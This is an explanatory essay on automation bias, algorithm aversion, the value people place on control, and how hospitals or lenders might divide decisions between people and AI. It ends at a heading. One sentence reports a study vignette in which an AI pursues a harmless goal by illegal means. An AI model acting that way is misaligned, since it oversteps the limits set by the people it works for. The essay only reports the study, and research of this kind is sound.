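Researchers at MIT and elsewhere compared members of the public with doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They showed 623 people without medical training 12 photographs each and asked whether each one showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI model was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. The researchers chose the photographs so that everyone saw the same number of the model's real errors.

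AI raised the public's accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent overall. Some people saw only its prediction and its confidence, while others also saw some form of explanation:

| What the AI displayed | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
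| Written explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations misled people most when the AI was wrong, but they also produced the largest overall gain in accuracy, 7.7 points, because the AI was right five times out of six. A company that measured only overall accuracy would choose the display with the worst automation bias. That might be the right choice at this error rate, but the company should know about the bias when it decides.

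The 153 primary care doctors had a harder task, naming up to three possible conditions from a photograph without a list of options. Their first answer was right 11.5 per cent of the time without AI, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Xu and colleagues found that experienced doctors benefited whether or not the AI was right. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, whereas people without training use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

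This explanation is plausible, but the experiment gives it only weak support. The doctors were already wrong almost nine times out of ten, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much, while the public started at about 70 per cent and could fall a long way. Xu and colleagues also warn that the two tasks are not directly comparable. Both groups did worse on the cases the AI got wrong when they saw its answer before giving their own. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Xu's own department, Columbia DBMI, says that the effect fades sharply with clinical training, "though not completely".

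### Whether training in AI protects them

Teaching doctors about AI might also help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Between June and August 2025, the physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and they could also use their usual references. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

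Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5 and 76.1 per cent.

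These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation affects someone who reads it. They cover all six cases, and both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the rest could not have been misled by its advice. Under the scoring plan in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians also earned points for relevant evidence and sensible next steps, and they could earn some of these despite a wrong diagnosis. However, the evidence about planted errors comes from just 22 physicians with three such cases each.

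The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the flawed recommendations were worse than none. Physicians working without ChatGPT might have scored about 73 per cent, in which case the mixture of good and bad advice did no net harm. They might instead have scored 85 per cent, in which case the good advice didn't help and the bad advice caused the whole gap.

Wrong information from any source can mislead people, so automation may not be to blame for the result. A physician might be just as likely to accept a wrong diagnosis from a colleague's referral letter. To test this, a trial would need another group that receives the same wrong recommendations, word for word, under a colleague's name. If that group did equally badly, the cause would be wrong advice in general, not the fact that it came from a machine.

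The objection makes little difference to a hospital that only wants to know whether its physicians will catch the software's errors. It matters more when the hospital looks for a remedy, because a course on the weaknesses of AI may do little to help physicians who would believe any confidently written paragraph.

### Physicians who did not learn from the results

Some indirect evidence supports the objection. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) adapted an experiment in which internet users had relied on a worthless classification of patients. They tested physicians instead and told them explicitly that an AI had made the classification. The physicians made much the same mistakes as the internet users. However, the two groups differed in more than what they were told about the AI, so the comparison does not provide the control group needed to test the objection.

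The 223 physicians took part in one of two online experiments. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. Recovery did not depend on the label in either experiment. In the first, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

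| | Treated: "high sensitivity" | Treated: "low sensitivity" | Rated effectiveness: "high" | Rated effectiveness: "low" | Correct rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | 89.3% | 55.7% | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2 (118 physicians) | 78.3% | 36.8% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

A physician could easily mistake the results for confirmation of the labels. In the first experiment, she would on average treat about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and see 19 recover, and treat about 17 of the others and see 12 recover. The recovery rate is about 70 per cent in both groups, but she sees more recoveries in the first because she treats more of its members. To notice this, she has to compare rates instead of counts. In the second experiment, she also has to notice that untreated patients recover just as often.

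Vinas and colleagues concede that it can be sensible to defer to an outside system when the disease is unknown. Nobody told the physicians whether the AI had been validated, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a good defence of the physicians' early decisions, but a weaker one of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 results.

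In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability predicted how they treated patients. The students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid's reliability but still followed its mistakes. A hospital therefore cannot replace the test with a survey of how much its staff trust the software.

### Why people accept a machine's errors

Automation bias has several possible explanations. People may avoid checking the computer's output because it takes effort, or because they think the computer knows better than they do. Other tasks may compete for their attention. They may also feel that the computer shares the responsibility and so try less hard, as people tend to do in groups. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish an account based on mental shortcuts from one based on excessive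 trust. What people say about a system is only weakly related to what they do with it, which is a problem for the trust account, at least if people know how much they trust the system.

If authority were the main cause, people would follow the computer even with contrary evidence in front of them. Skitka tested this with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined they were flying an aircraft with two engines, and that the computer told them to shut down one engine while the gauges showed the other was failing. They made 18 choices, each with a different combination of distance from an airport and stated reliability of the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Most students chose whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students, who made similar choices about an overheating car, averaged −0.01.

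Skitka concludes that the students in the flight simulator had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and preferring the computer. This makes saved effort or divided attention a more likely explanation than deference to the computer's authority. But the scenarios gave the reliability of each source as a percentage, which real cockpits don't, and nobody's safety depended on the answer. The students also split into two clusters in the aircraft scenario, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges, which the average doesn't show.

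People might also look at a contrary reading without taking it in. In another simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were likely to "remember" expected signs of a problem when those signs had not been there. Either they saw what the computer had led them to expect, or they misremembered afterwards what they had seen.

Divided attention has less support. If the aid had led Skitka's students to shift their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their steering should have improved, but it didn't. A better test would keep the aid the same and make the steering harder or easier.

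The evidence on shared responsibility is mixed. Students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but they said so after the task and may have been making an excuse. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also compared 48 pairs of students with 48 working alone, and the pairs made as many errors. A second person can catch errors but is also someone else to rely on, and these effects may have cancelled out. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in Mosier and colleagues' study. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. BrainFacts likewise reports that reminding people of their responsibility for a hiring decision did not help.

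The study of pairs also suggests that the two kinds of error have partly different causes. Students who had learned about automation bias beforehand followed fewer wrong directives (2.59 out of six, against 3.84 with ordinary instructions) but missed as many unannounced events. A directive gives a forewarned person an occasion to check, which is missing when the computer fails to announce an event.

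### What planted errors miss

The machines in these experiments fail far more often than most that a hospital would buy. Recommendations were wrong in half of the cases for one group in Qazi and colleagues' trial, and for 12 of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study. People who notice several errors within an hour may become suspicious, so the test could understate how readily they would accept a rare error after months of good service. Dratsch and colleagues' study did start with ten correct suggestions, but that gives people much less experience of a reliable machine than months of use would.

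Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, because software often goes wrong where the image itself is misleading, and a radiologist may struggle with the same scan. Suppose that on scans with planted errors, radiologists are right 80 per cent of the time without help and 50 per cent with the wrong advice, and that on scans the software really gets wrong, the figures are 40 and 30 per cent. The measured bias is smaller for the real errors, 10 points instead of 30, but the radiologists correct fewer of them. A hospital that wants to predict its team's accuracy should therefore collect real errors where it can, as Xu and colleagues did.

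People in an experiment may also check more carefully than usual because they know someone is watching, or less carefully because no patient will suffer. Evidence from ordinary practice is scarce and harder to interpret. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how many of these errors the clinicians would have made by themselves.

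*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a randomised trial with real patients. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from other doctors' notes, which is evidence against doctors copying from the chatbot wholesale. The comparison did not single out cases in which the chatbot was wrong, so it does not show what doctors do with a wrong suggestion.

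A hospital could test radiologists under more normal conditions by adding a few old scans with falsified automated outputs to their daily work. It would tell them that this happens but not when, and reveal each planted case before anyone acted on it. If 20 radiologists each read one such scan a week, the hospital would collect about 1,000 answers in a year, and planted errors would still be rare enough that nobody would expect the next one.

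## Finding out why people want to keep control

A hospital might find that its software is more accurate alone than with a radiologist, but that its patients still want a radiologist to decide. How the hospital should respond depends on their reasons. Patients who wrongly believe that radiologists are more accurate need to see the accuracy results, but more results won't change the minds of those who have seen them and still want a person to decide.

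### The manual-mode experiments

In the first study by Arnestad and colleagues, 97 Americans chose online between a self-driving car with a manual mode and one without. Most wanted the manual mode, even though it cost 10 per cent more. This was true whether or not they already owned a car with autonomous features.

The later studies looked at how having a manual mode affects a car owner's reputation after an accident. Dinerstein describes one in which 136 Norwegians read about someone who buys a fully autonomous car in 2035. The car is safer than human drivers, but it swerves into traffic and severely hurts two people. Half the participants read that the car had no manual mode, while the other half read that it had one and that the owner had chosen to let the car drive itself. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how morally responsible the owner was, how much criticism and punishment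 the owner deserved, how angry they felt, and how liable the owner and the manufacturer were.

Participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They held the manufacturer more liable than the owner in both cases, but less so when there was a manual mode. Participants who owned cars with some self-driving ability, such as Teslas, responded the same way.

Arnestad and colleagues found the same pattern with three other invented disasters. A robot surgeon mistook a healthy artery for a tumour and killed the patient. An AI radiologist mistook an early cancer for healthy tissue, and the patient eventually died. A financial planner left a widow's account to a stock-picking robot, which put all her money into a company that went bankrupt hours later. In each case, survey participants shifted some of the blame from the manufacturer or hospital to the person using the machine if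 it had a manual mode. A company that sells a manual mode could therefore charge more and take less of the blame when its product fails. Courts apply their own rules, however, and may not assign blame as the participants did.

To find out why the blame shifts, the researchers asked 454 Americans about an autonomous car that accidentally injured a child. They measured two possible mediators, or beliefs that might explain how a manual mode affects blame. These were perceived causation, the belief that the owner helped to cause the accident, and counterfactual cognition, the thought that the owner could have prevented it by acting differently. A manual mode strengthened both beliefs, and people who held them more strongly blamed the owner more. These results fit the idea that the beliefs lead to blame but don't prove it, because someone who already blames the owner may look for a way in which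 the owner caused the accident.

Even when participants read that the AI was less likely to err than a person, the manual mode still counted against the owner. Arnestad and colleagues suggest that people thought the owner could have done better at that moment, even if the car was safer in general. Suppose, for illustration, that owners who take over prevent one crash and cause three. After a crash, people can picture the owner preventing it, but they can't see the three crashes that were avoided because owners left their cars alone.

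People sometimes blame the AI more than the human. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants did so when they read about a person who set an AI a harmless goal, which it then pursued by illegal means. But when the person and the AI made the same decision or performed the same action, participants blamed the person more. A manual mode may have its effect because it lets observers blame the person for deciding not to use it.

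### Whether the buyers made a mistake

Arnestad and colleagues conclude that people's desire for "illusory control" has real costs. Their later studies support this better than the first one does, because it can be sensible to pay for an option and never use it. A spare tyre can be worth buying even if the driver never has a puncture. Similarly, a manual mode might get the car out of a flooded street or onto a ferry where a deckhand directs traffic by hand, and it might keep the car usable if the manufacturer goes bankrupt and stops updating the software. A better average driving record gives little information about any of these situations.

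Whether the manual mode is worth its price depends on how the owner would use it. Suppose it adds $4,000 to the price of a car. Over ten years, the owner uses it 20 times to free the car when it gets stuck, which saves her $150 each time, or $3,000 in all. She also takes over ten times when the car is driving correctly, and the added risk of a crash costs her an average of $50 each time, or $500 in all. The manual mode then saves her $2,500, which is $1,500 less than she paid for it. It is worth the price only if knowing she can take over is worth at least $150 a year to her.

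A manual mode can make its owner worse off even if it is free, because she may use it badly and other people may blame her for not using it. Economists often assume that a free option can't make anyone worse off, since people can ignore it. Buyers who overlooked the risk of blame made a mistake, but the first study can't show how many overlooked it. Researchers could find out by telling half of the buyers about this risk before they choose.

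The choice was also hypothetical, so nobody paid the extra 10 per cent. Some participants may not have believed the car drove better than they did. A manufacturer could learn more by offering several kinds of manual mode. Buyers who would accept one that works only when the car has stopped probably want to be able to move the car themselves if it gets stuck. Those who insist on being able to take over at motorway speed may think they can prevent crashes, or may simply like being in charge.

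### What would change each person's mind

Five reasons for wanting control can lead to the same request, but each predicts that something different would satisfy the person who makes it.

| Why she wants control | What should weaken the demand |
|---|---|
| She has seen the machine make mistakes | Seeing the person's mistakes on the same cases |
| She wants some say in the result | Permission to make small adjustments |
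| She values making the decision | A large enough gain from handing it over |
| She thinks her case is unusual | Evidence that the machine has taken the unusual facts into account |
| She wants someone to be accountable | A named person who answers for mistakes, even without an override |

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested the effect of seeing mistakes. Participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a person make them, both or neither. Those who had watched the algorithm were less willing to let their earnings depend on its future forecasts. If radiologists want control because they have seen the software make mistakes, we would expect them to overrule it more often in the week after a well-known mistake, even if its error rate hasn't changed.

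Showing people the two error rates won't convince everyone. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), Dietvorst and Bharti argue that people care much more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one than about the same difference between two bad forecasts. Suppose an algorithm always misses by five points, while a human forecaster is exactly right one time in five and otherwise misses by ten. Someone who cares most about perfect forecasts might still choose the human, whose average miss is eight points. She understands the error rates but disagrees about how to count errors, so a hospital would have to discuss with her which errors matter.

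In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, how much people could adjust an algorithm's forecasts made little difference to how willing they were to use it. This suggests that they wanted some control rather than a lot of it. Designers could therefore set tight limits on adjustments, which would also limit the damage they can do. A self-driving car, for example, could let its passenger choose the route and the following distance without letting her take over the brakes.

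*Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) studied this kind of control in a video game in which a person and an AI cook soup together. Players could encourage or discourage the AI from doing jobs such as putting onions in the pot or delivering dishes. They considered the AI more effective and more enjoyable to work with when they could direct it. McDonald and Gonzalez argue that a good partnership should satisfy people's preferences as well as achieve a high score. This is convincing for a cooking game, where enjoyment is the purpose. If a doctor in a hospital feels that the software works better when she directs it, that is a reason to measure whether her direction improves the results.

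The experiments on unusual cases come mostly from medicine. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people worried that an automated provider would overlook what was unique about them. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted it more, and the resistance disappeared when the researchers described the automated care as personalised. A patient with a rare condition may be right to worry, because the software may have learned from few people like her. But many more people feel unusual than are unusual in a way that affects their diagnosis. A hospital can ask a worried patient which facts she thinks the software will miss and check whether it uses them.

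Accountability has the weakest evidence of the five. Arnestad and colleagues studied whom people blame after an accident, which doesn't show that buyers wanted a manual mode so that someone would be accountable. A buyer with that motive would be choosing badly, since the manual mode makes her more likely to be held accountable herself. A doctor who expects the blame for every mistake has a reason to insist on the final say, but she may also welcome software that can share the blame. A hospital could test whether patients want accountability or control by describing two arrangements to them, one with a named doctor who answers for the software's mistakes but can't overrule it, and one with a doctor who can overrule it but doesn't answer for the result. Patients who want accountability should choose the first.

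Designers can also ask people for their reasons. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, showed more than 450 people from over 30 countries pairs of fictional systems, such as a driverless truck and a driverless bus, and asked which they would trust more and why. She sorted about 3,000 written answers into four lines of reasoning, one of which she called human favouritism. People gave this reason even though both systems in each pair were automated. Open questions can reveal reasons that a designer hadn't considered, but people may not know which reason drives their choice, so a designer still has to change one thing at a time and see who changes their mind.

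### Measuring a control premium

A control premium is the expected payoff a person gives up in order to make the decision themselves. If handing over a decision is worth 80 and making it oneself is worth 70, keeping control costs 10, or 12.5 per cent of what was available. But three people could all keep control at this cost for different reasons:

| | She expects from deciding herself | She expects from the machine | She knowingly gives up | She actually gives up |
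|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows both values | 70 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| She overrates herself | 85 | 80 | Nothing | 10 |
| She underrates the machine | 70 | 65 | Nothing | 10 |

Only the woman who knows both values is accepting a loss in order to keep control. The other two think they are choosing the better option, and accurate information might change their minds. A researcher who records only the choice and the result would wrongly attribute all three losses to a desire for control. To avoid this, the researcher has to ask people what they expect from each option before they choose.

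In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants choose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately state how likely each of them was to get it right. By their own estimates, participants would have maximised their expected earnings by betting on themselves in 56.4 per cent of the decisions, but they bet on themselves in 64.9 per cent. The average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings to keep control.

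The partner in that experiment was a person, so part of what looks like algorithm aversion may be a reluctance to hand a decision to anybody. A researcher can separate this general reluctance from aversion to machines by offering some participants a machine and others a human expert with the same record. If people give up 10 to avoid the expert and 14 to avoid the machine, only the extra 4 is due to the machine.

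Some people might keep control because it lets them choose a gamble they like better, not because they value the choice itself. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) ruled out this explanation in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. They first found the point at which a participant thought keeping a decision and delegating it were equally good. They then measured how much each of the two resulting gambles was worth to her with no decision attached. If she valued the gamble from delegating more, the difference was what she had been giving up for the right to decide. A large majority of participants valued that right for its own sake.

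A single choice to keep control shows only the minimum a participant would pay for it. If keeping control is worth 70 and she keeps it when delegating is worth 80, her premium is at least 10, but it could be 30. To narrow the range, the researcher can raise the value of delegating until she delegates. If she keeps control at 84 and delegates at 88, her premium is between 14 and 18.

Laboratory premiums are a poor guide to what people would give up to keep control in medicine or driving, because nobody's health depended on the quiz and no bystander could be hurt. A patient might give up more for control over an operation because it matters more to her, or less because a mistake would do so much harm. A hospital that needs the figure would have to measure it with its own patients and decisions.

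### People often accept the machine

People do not always prefer human judgment to a machine's. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people numerical advice on tasks such as guessing someone's weight from a photograph. Participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm changed their own estimates more than those who thought it came from people.

This can be reconciled with the research on algorithm aversion because the two groups of participants had different choices. People who received advice kept the final decision, whereas those in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments had to let either the algorithm or a person determine their earnings. Someone can take an algorithm's advice seriously and still refuse to let it decide, just as many people who rely on a navigation app would object to it controlling the steering.

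Whether people want to keep control also depends on the setting. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI when they thought both that it was more capable than a person and that the decision didn't need to be personalised. If either condition was missing, they tended to prefer a person. They might therefore accept a machine's stock forecast but reject its diagnosis of skin cancer, even if both were more accurate than an expert's. Proof of accuracy addresses only the first condition, so a hospital that publishes its software's results may persuade few patients who think their case needs individual attention.

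People in these studies also appeared more favourable to AI in measures of attitude than in measures of behaviour. A bank that asks customers whether they like the idea of automated advice may therefore overestimate how many will use it. Aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use, so it may not fade just because people become more familiar with technology. But countries differ in many other ways, and comparing them can't show how aversion would change within one country over time.

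Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, argue that some earlier experiments favoured the human by telling participants little about how accurate the algorithm was. People may have rejected the algorithm because they assumed it was worse. In three conjoint experiments, 841 participants compared human and algorithmic decision-makers in finance and dating. The options varied in both how good the results would be and how much control the participant would keep, so that the researchers could work out how much each feature mattered to people's choices.

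They found little evidence that people reject algorithms by default. Both the benefits and the degree of control affected the choice, and people weighed them differently in finance and in dating. A bank could use the same method to put a price on control. If customers are equally happy with a fund that earns 6 per cent and gives them no say, and one that earns 5 per cent and lets them veto trades, they value the veto at one percentage point of return a year. That price would be hypothetical until customers had to give up real returns.

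### Choosing an adviser over a better delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared what people preferred with what worked best when the same AI was available in three roles. The 243 participants played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Players didn't know how much the chips were worth to the others. Each person played three games, with the AI in a different role each time. As an Advisor, it proposed a trade that the player could accept or change. As a Coach, it commented on the player's own proposal. As a Delegate, it traded on the player's behalf. On every turn, players could ignore the AI and act for themselves.

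Forty-four per cent of participants liked the Advisor best, and only 19 per cent preferred the Delegate. But groups' total earnings rose significantly only when they had access to the Delegate. The AI proposed better trades than the players did in all three games, but players with an Advisor or a Coach often changed or rejected its suggestions. Zhu and colleagues call this a human filter, and it would appear as a low retention rate in the team-accuracy formula.

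Players who preferred the Advisor may have been acting in their own interests, because much of the benefit of delegating went to other people. Players without assistance earned 21.6 per cent more when someone else delegated, but there was only suggestive evidence that delegating helped the person who did it. Suppose that delegating would earn a player 2 more and each of the two other players 3 more, and that she would pay up to 3 to keep control. If she cares only about herself, she is right to keep control, but the group earns 8 less. An employer who wants the best total result would have to make delegating attractive to each employee, and telling them that it earns the group more might not be enough.

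Players might also have liked the Advisor because they learned from it, or because making trades was the enjoyable part of the game. Zhu and colleagues warn that their results come from one simplified game and might not hold for other kinds of negotiation. A real buyer negotiating for a house also has wishes she hasn't told the AI about, so some of her changes to its proposals would be improvements.

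### Why the preference needs measuring more than once

A company that measured its customers' attitudes a few years ago may be relying on an outdated result. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed representative samples of about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and again in mid-2023. It offered them four levels of control: a person decides alone, a person decides with AI's help, AI decides but a person can intervene, or AI decides alone. The share who wanted people to decide without AI rose from 18 to 26 per cent, and the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 per cent.

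ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, but the many news stories about AI in that period and other events could also have changed people's minds. Acceptance fell significantly in only four of the seven situations surveyed. Differences by gender, language region and education also grew, so an average could hide a group that strongly objects. The second survey is three years old, and opinion may have moved in either direction since.

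Even in 2023, about three-quarters of respondents did not insist on a decision without AI. But a survey of what people find acceptable doesn't show what they would give up to have a person decide. Someone who says that a person should decide might or might not still say so if it meant waiting six months for a scan. A lender or hospital that wants to find out should include the delay, cost or loss of accuracy in the question.

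### When to honour the preference, inform it or leave it aside

The designer should start by giving people accurate information, because some will change their minds and the rest will be making an informed choice. The information has to address each person's stated reason for wanting control. Someone who overrates herself needs to see her own results next to the machine's, and someone who has just seen the machine fail needs to know how often it fails. A buyer who expects a manual mode to protect her should be told how much warning she would get and that other people may blame her if she doesn't use it.

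The designer should also state the cost in terms that people can compare with what they gain. An investor might accept a return one percentage point lower in order to choose her own shares. Over 30 years, $100,000 grows to about $574,000 at 6 per cent a year, but only about $432,000 at 5 per cent. If she knows this and still wants to choose, the designer should normally honour her preference, because the money is hers and she may enjoy choosing shares enough to accept the lower return.

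A preference for control deserves less weight when acting on it can harm other people. A driver who takes over from a safer car endangers pedestrians who get nothing from her enjoyment of driving. A loan officer may enjoy overruling the software, but she harms the applicants she wrongly refuses. In both cases, the designer should set aside the person's enjoyment and ask whether she improves the decision. If she has relevant information that the machine lacks, that is a reason to give her some authority.

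Patients are harder to classify. A patient who wants a doctor rather than an automated system to diagnose her mostly risks her own health, but she may also take up time the doctor could spend on someone else. A hospital could reasonably offer her the choice if it has enough doctors, and refuse if this would mean long waits for everyone.

The designer should also refuse requests for control that people couldn't use. If a driver would have only one second to react, a manual mode would leave her to blame for a crash she couldn't prevent. It would be more honest to sell the car without one, or to let her ask the car to pull over safely. This may disappoint buyers, but otherwise they would find out in an emergency that the manual mode doesn't work.

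Even a mistaken preference for control can matter if people will refuse to use the machine without it. Suppose that a machine is right 90 per cent of the time and people are right 80 per cent of the time. If only 30 per cent of people agree to use the machine when they can't adjust its answers, average accuracy is 83 per cent. If small adjustments lower the machine's accuracy to 88 per cent but persuade 70 per cent of people to use it, the average rises to 85.6 per cent. Removing the adjustments would then reduce average accuracy, even though the machine itself would be more accurate. If more than 56 per cent of people would use the machine without adjustments, the designer should remove them.

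## Choosing which decisions go to the machine

A hospital can use different arrangements for different kinds of scan. Software that reads scans better than radiologists on average may still be worse at some kinds, and a radiologist who would only add errors on the easy scans might improve the results on the hard ones. The hospital should therefore compare radiologists and software for each kind of scan as well as overall.

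### What each decision costs

Error rates alone don't settle who should decide. It also matters how much harm each kind of error does, whether a person has time to decide, whether anyone can reverse a wrong decision, how much the person's work costs, and how much people value having a person in control. A hospital or lender can combine these into an expected cost, which is the average cost per case of deciding many similar cases in the same way:

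**expected cost = (chance of each kind of error × its cost, added up) + labour + delay − value of control**

It then gives that kind of case to whichever party has the lower expected cost. Here are a lender's invented figures for a doubtful loan application, leaving out the value of control:

| | Software | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a bad loan, at $4,000 each | 5% chance: $200 | 4% chance: $160 |
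| Refusing a good loan, at $500 each | 10% chance: $50 | 8% chance: $40 |
| Labour | $0 | $60 |
| Delay | $0 | $10 |
| Expected cost | $250 | $270 |

The software costs $20 less, even though the officer makes fewer errors of both kinds. But the $500 is only the lender's lost profit. If a wrong refusal also costs the applicant $2,000, the totals become $450 for the software and $430 for the officer. A lender that counts only its own losses would choose the software, but a regulator that also counts the applicant's would choose the officer.

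The cost of an error also depends on whether someone can reverse it. Suppose an error costs $1,000 if it stands and $100 if someone notices and corrects it. If people notice four errors in five, the average cost is $280. Decisions that are easy to reverse are therefore safer to automate, provided that someone notices the errors. When a decision can't wait, a person may be too slow to make it, however accurate she is.

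A lender can look up its wages and past defaults, but some of these terms have no market price. Examples are a missed cancer, an applicant's wish to have a person consider her case, and the skill a loan officer loses when software takes over the applications she used to practise on. The lender can leave such a term blank and work out how large it would have to be to change the decision. In the table, having a person decide would have to be worth more than $20 per application. People who can't agree on an exact value may still agree on whether it is above or below $20.

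### Passing the doubtful cases to a person

To divide cases in this way, the hospital has to recognise the doubtful ones before anyone knows the right answer. Deferral usually relies on the machine's confidence:

1. The software gives each answer a score for how likely it is to be right.
2. The hospital checks these scores against old scans with known diagnoses. The scores are calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of the answers that score 0.90 are right. If they aren't, the hospital replaces each score with the share of answers at that score that turned out to be right.
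3. The hospital chooses a threshold, such as 0.95.
4. Answers that score above the threshold stand, and a radiologist reads the other scans.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital has 10,000 scans. On the 8,000 where the software is confident, it errs 1 per cent of the time and radiologists err 7 per cent. On the other 2,000, where it is unsure, the software errs 16 per cent of the time and radiologists err 12 per cent.

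| Who decides | Errors on confident cases | Errors on doubtful cases | Total errors | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 560 | 240 | 800 | 10,000 |
| Software alone | 80 | 320 | 400 | 0 |
| Split between them | 80 | 240 | 320 | 2,000 |

The split makes 80 fewer errors than the software alone and takes 2,000 reviews, or 25 reviews per error avoided. If a review costs $20, avoiding an error costs $500. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes the same trade-off for a single case, where consulting an expert costs a fixed amount plus a penalty if she is wrong. When all errors cost the same, a case should go to a person if

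**(machine's error rate − person's error rate) × cost of an error > cost of a review**

For the doubtful scans, the difference is 0.04, so review is worthwhile if an error costs more than 25 times as much as a review. For the confident scans, the difference is negative, so review would do harm even if it were free.

Unequal error costs can reverse this result. Suppose the errors on the 2,000 doubtful scans are of two kinds:

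| | Missed cancers | False alarms | Total errors | Cost if a missed cancer counts as ten false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 40 | 280 | 320 | 680 |
| Radiologists | 100 | 140 | 240 | 1,140 |

The radiologists make fewer errors than the software but miss 60 more cancers. If a missed cancer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, the hospital should leave the doubtful scans to the software as well. If the software missed more cancers instead, the greater harm of a missed cancer would strengthen the case for review by radiologists. A hospital can also use a different threshold for each answer, for example accepting "cancer" at 0.90 but requiring 0.99 for "clear".

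### A split tested on fact-checkers

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how decisions should be split between people and AI. They asked 1,501 people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, after showing them GPT-4o's estimate of the probability. The participants were right 73.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o would have been right 73.3 per cent of the time by itself. From these averages alone, it would seem to matter little who decided.

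Whether people did better than the AI depended on how confident the AI was. When it gave a statement a probability of 50 per cent, it was no better than a coin toss, while people were right 62 per cent of the time. When it gave a probability below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, people did worse than if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore predicted that the best policy would automate the confident cases and leave the uncertain ones to people.

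They tested this policy and four others on new participants. Splitting the statements between people and the AI did best, and it also beat full automation. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain statements made no detectable difference. The predicted accuracy of every policy was within 1.6 percentage points of the accuracy observed. This is unusually direct evidence for deferral, but the participants were members of the public checking facts, and they learned the right answer after each statement, which professionals often don't.

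People took an average of 46.8 seconds per statement. At that speed, the 25 reviews needed to avoid one error in the hospital example would take about 20 minutes, and reading a scan properly takes longer than reviewing a statement.

Dividing decisions between people and a machine may lose its value as the machine improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would send far fewer statements to people, though still a substantial share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. They calculated this from the first experiment without testing new participants, assuming that people would respond to the newer model's estimates as they did to the old one's. A hospital that upgrades its software should check whether human reviews still improve accuracy before continuing to pay for them.

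### Predicting the person's mistakes as well

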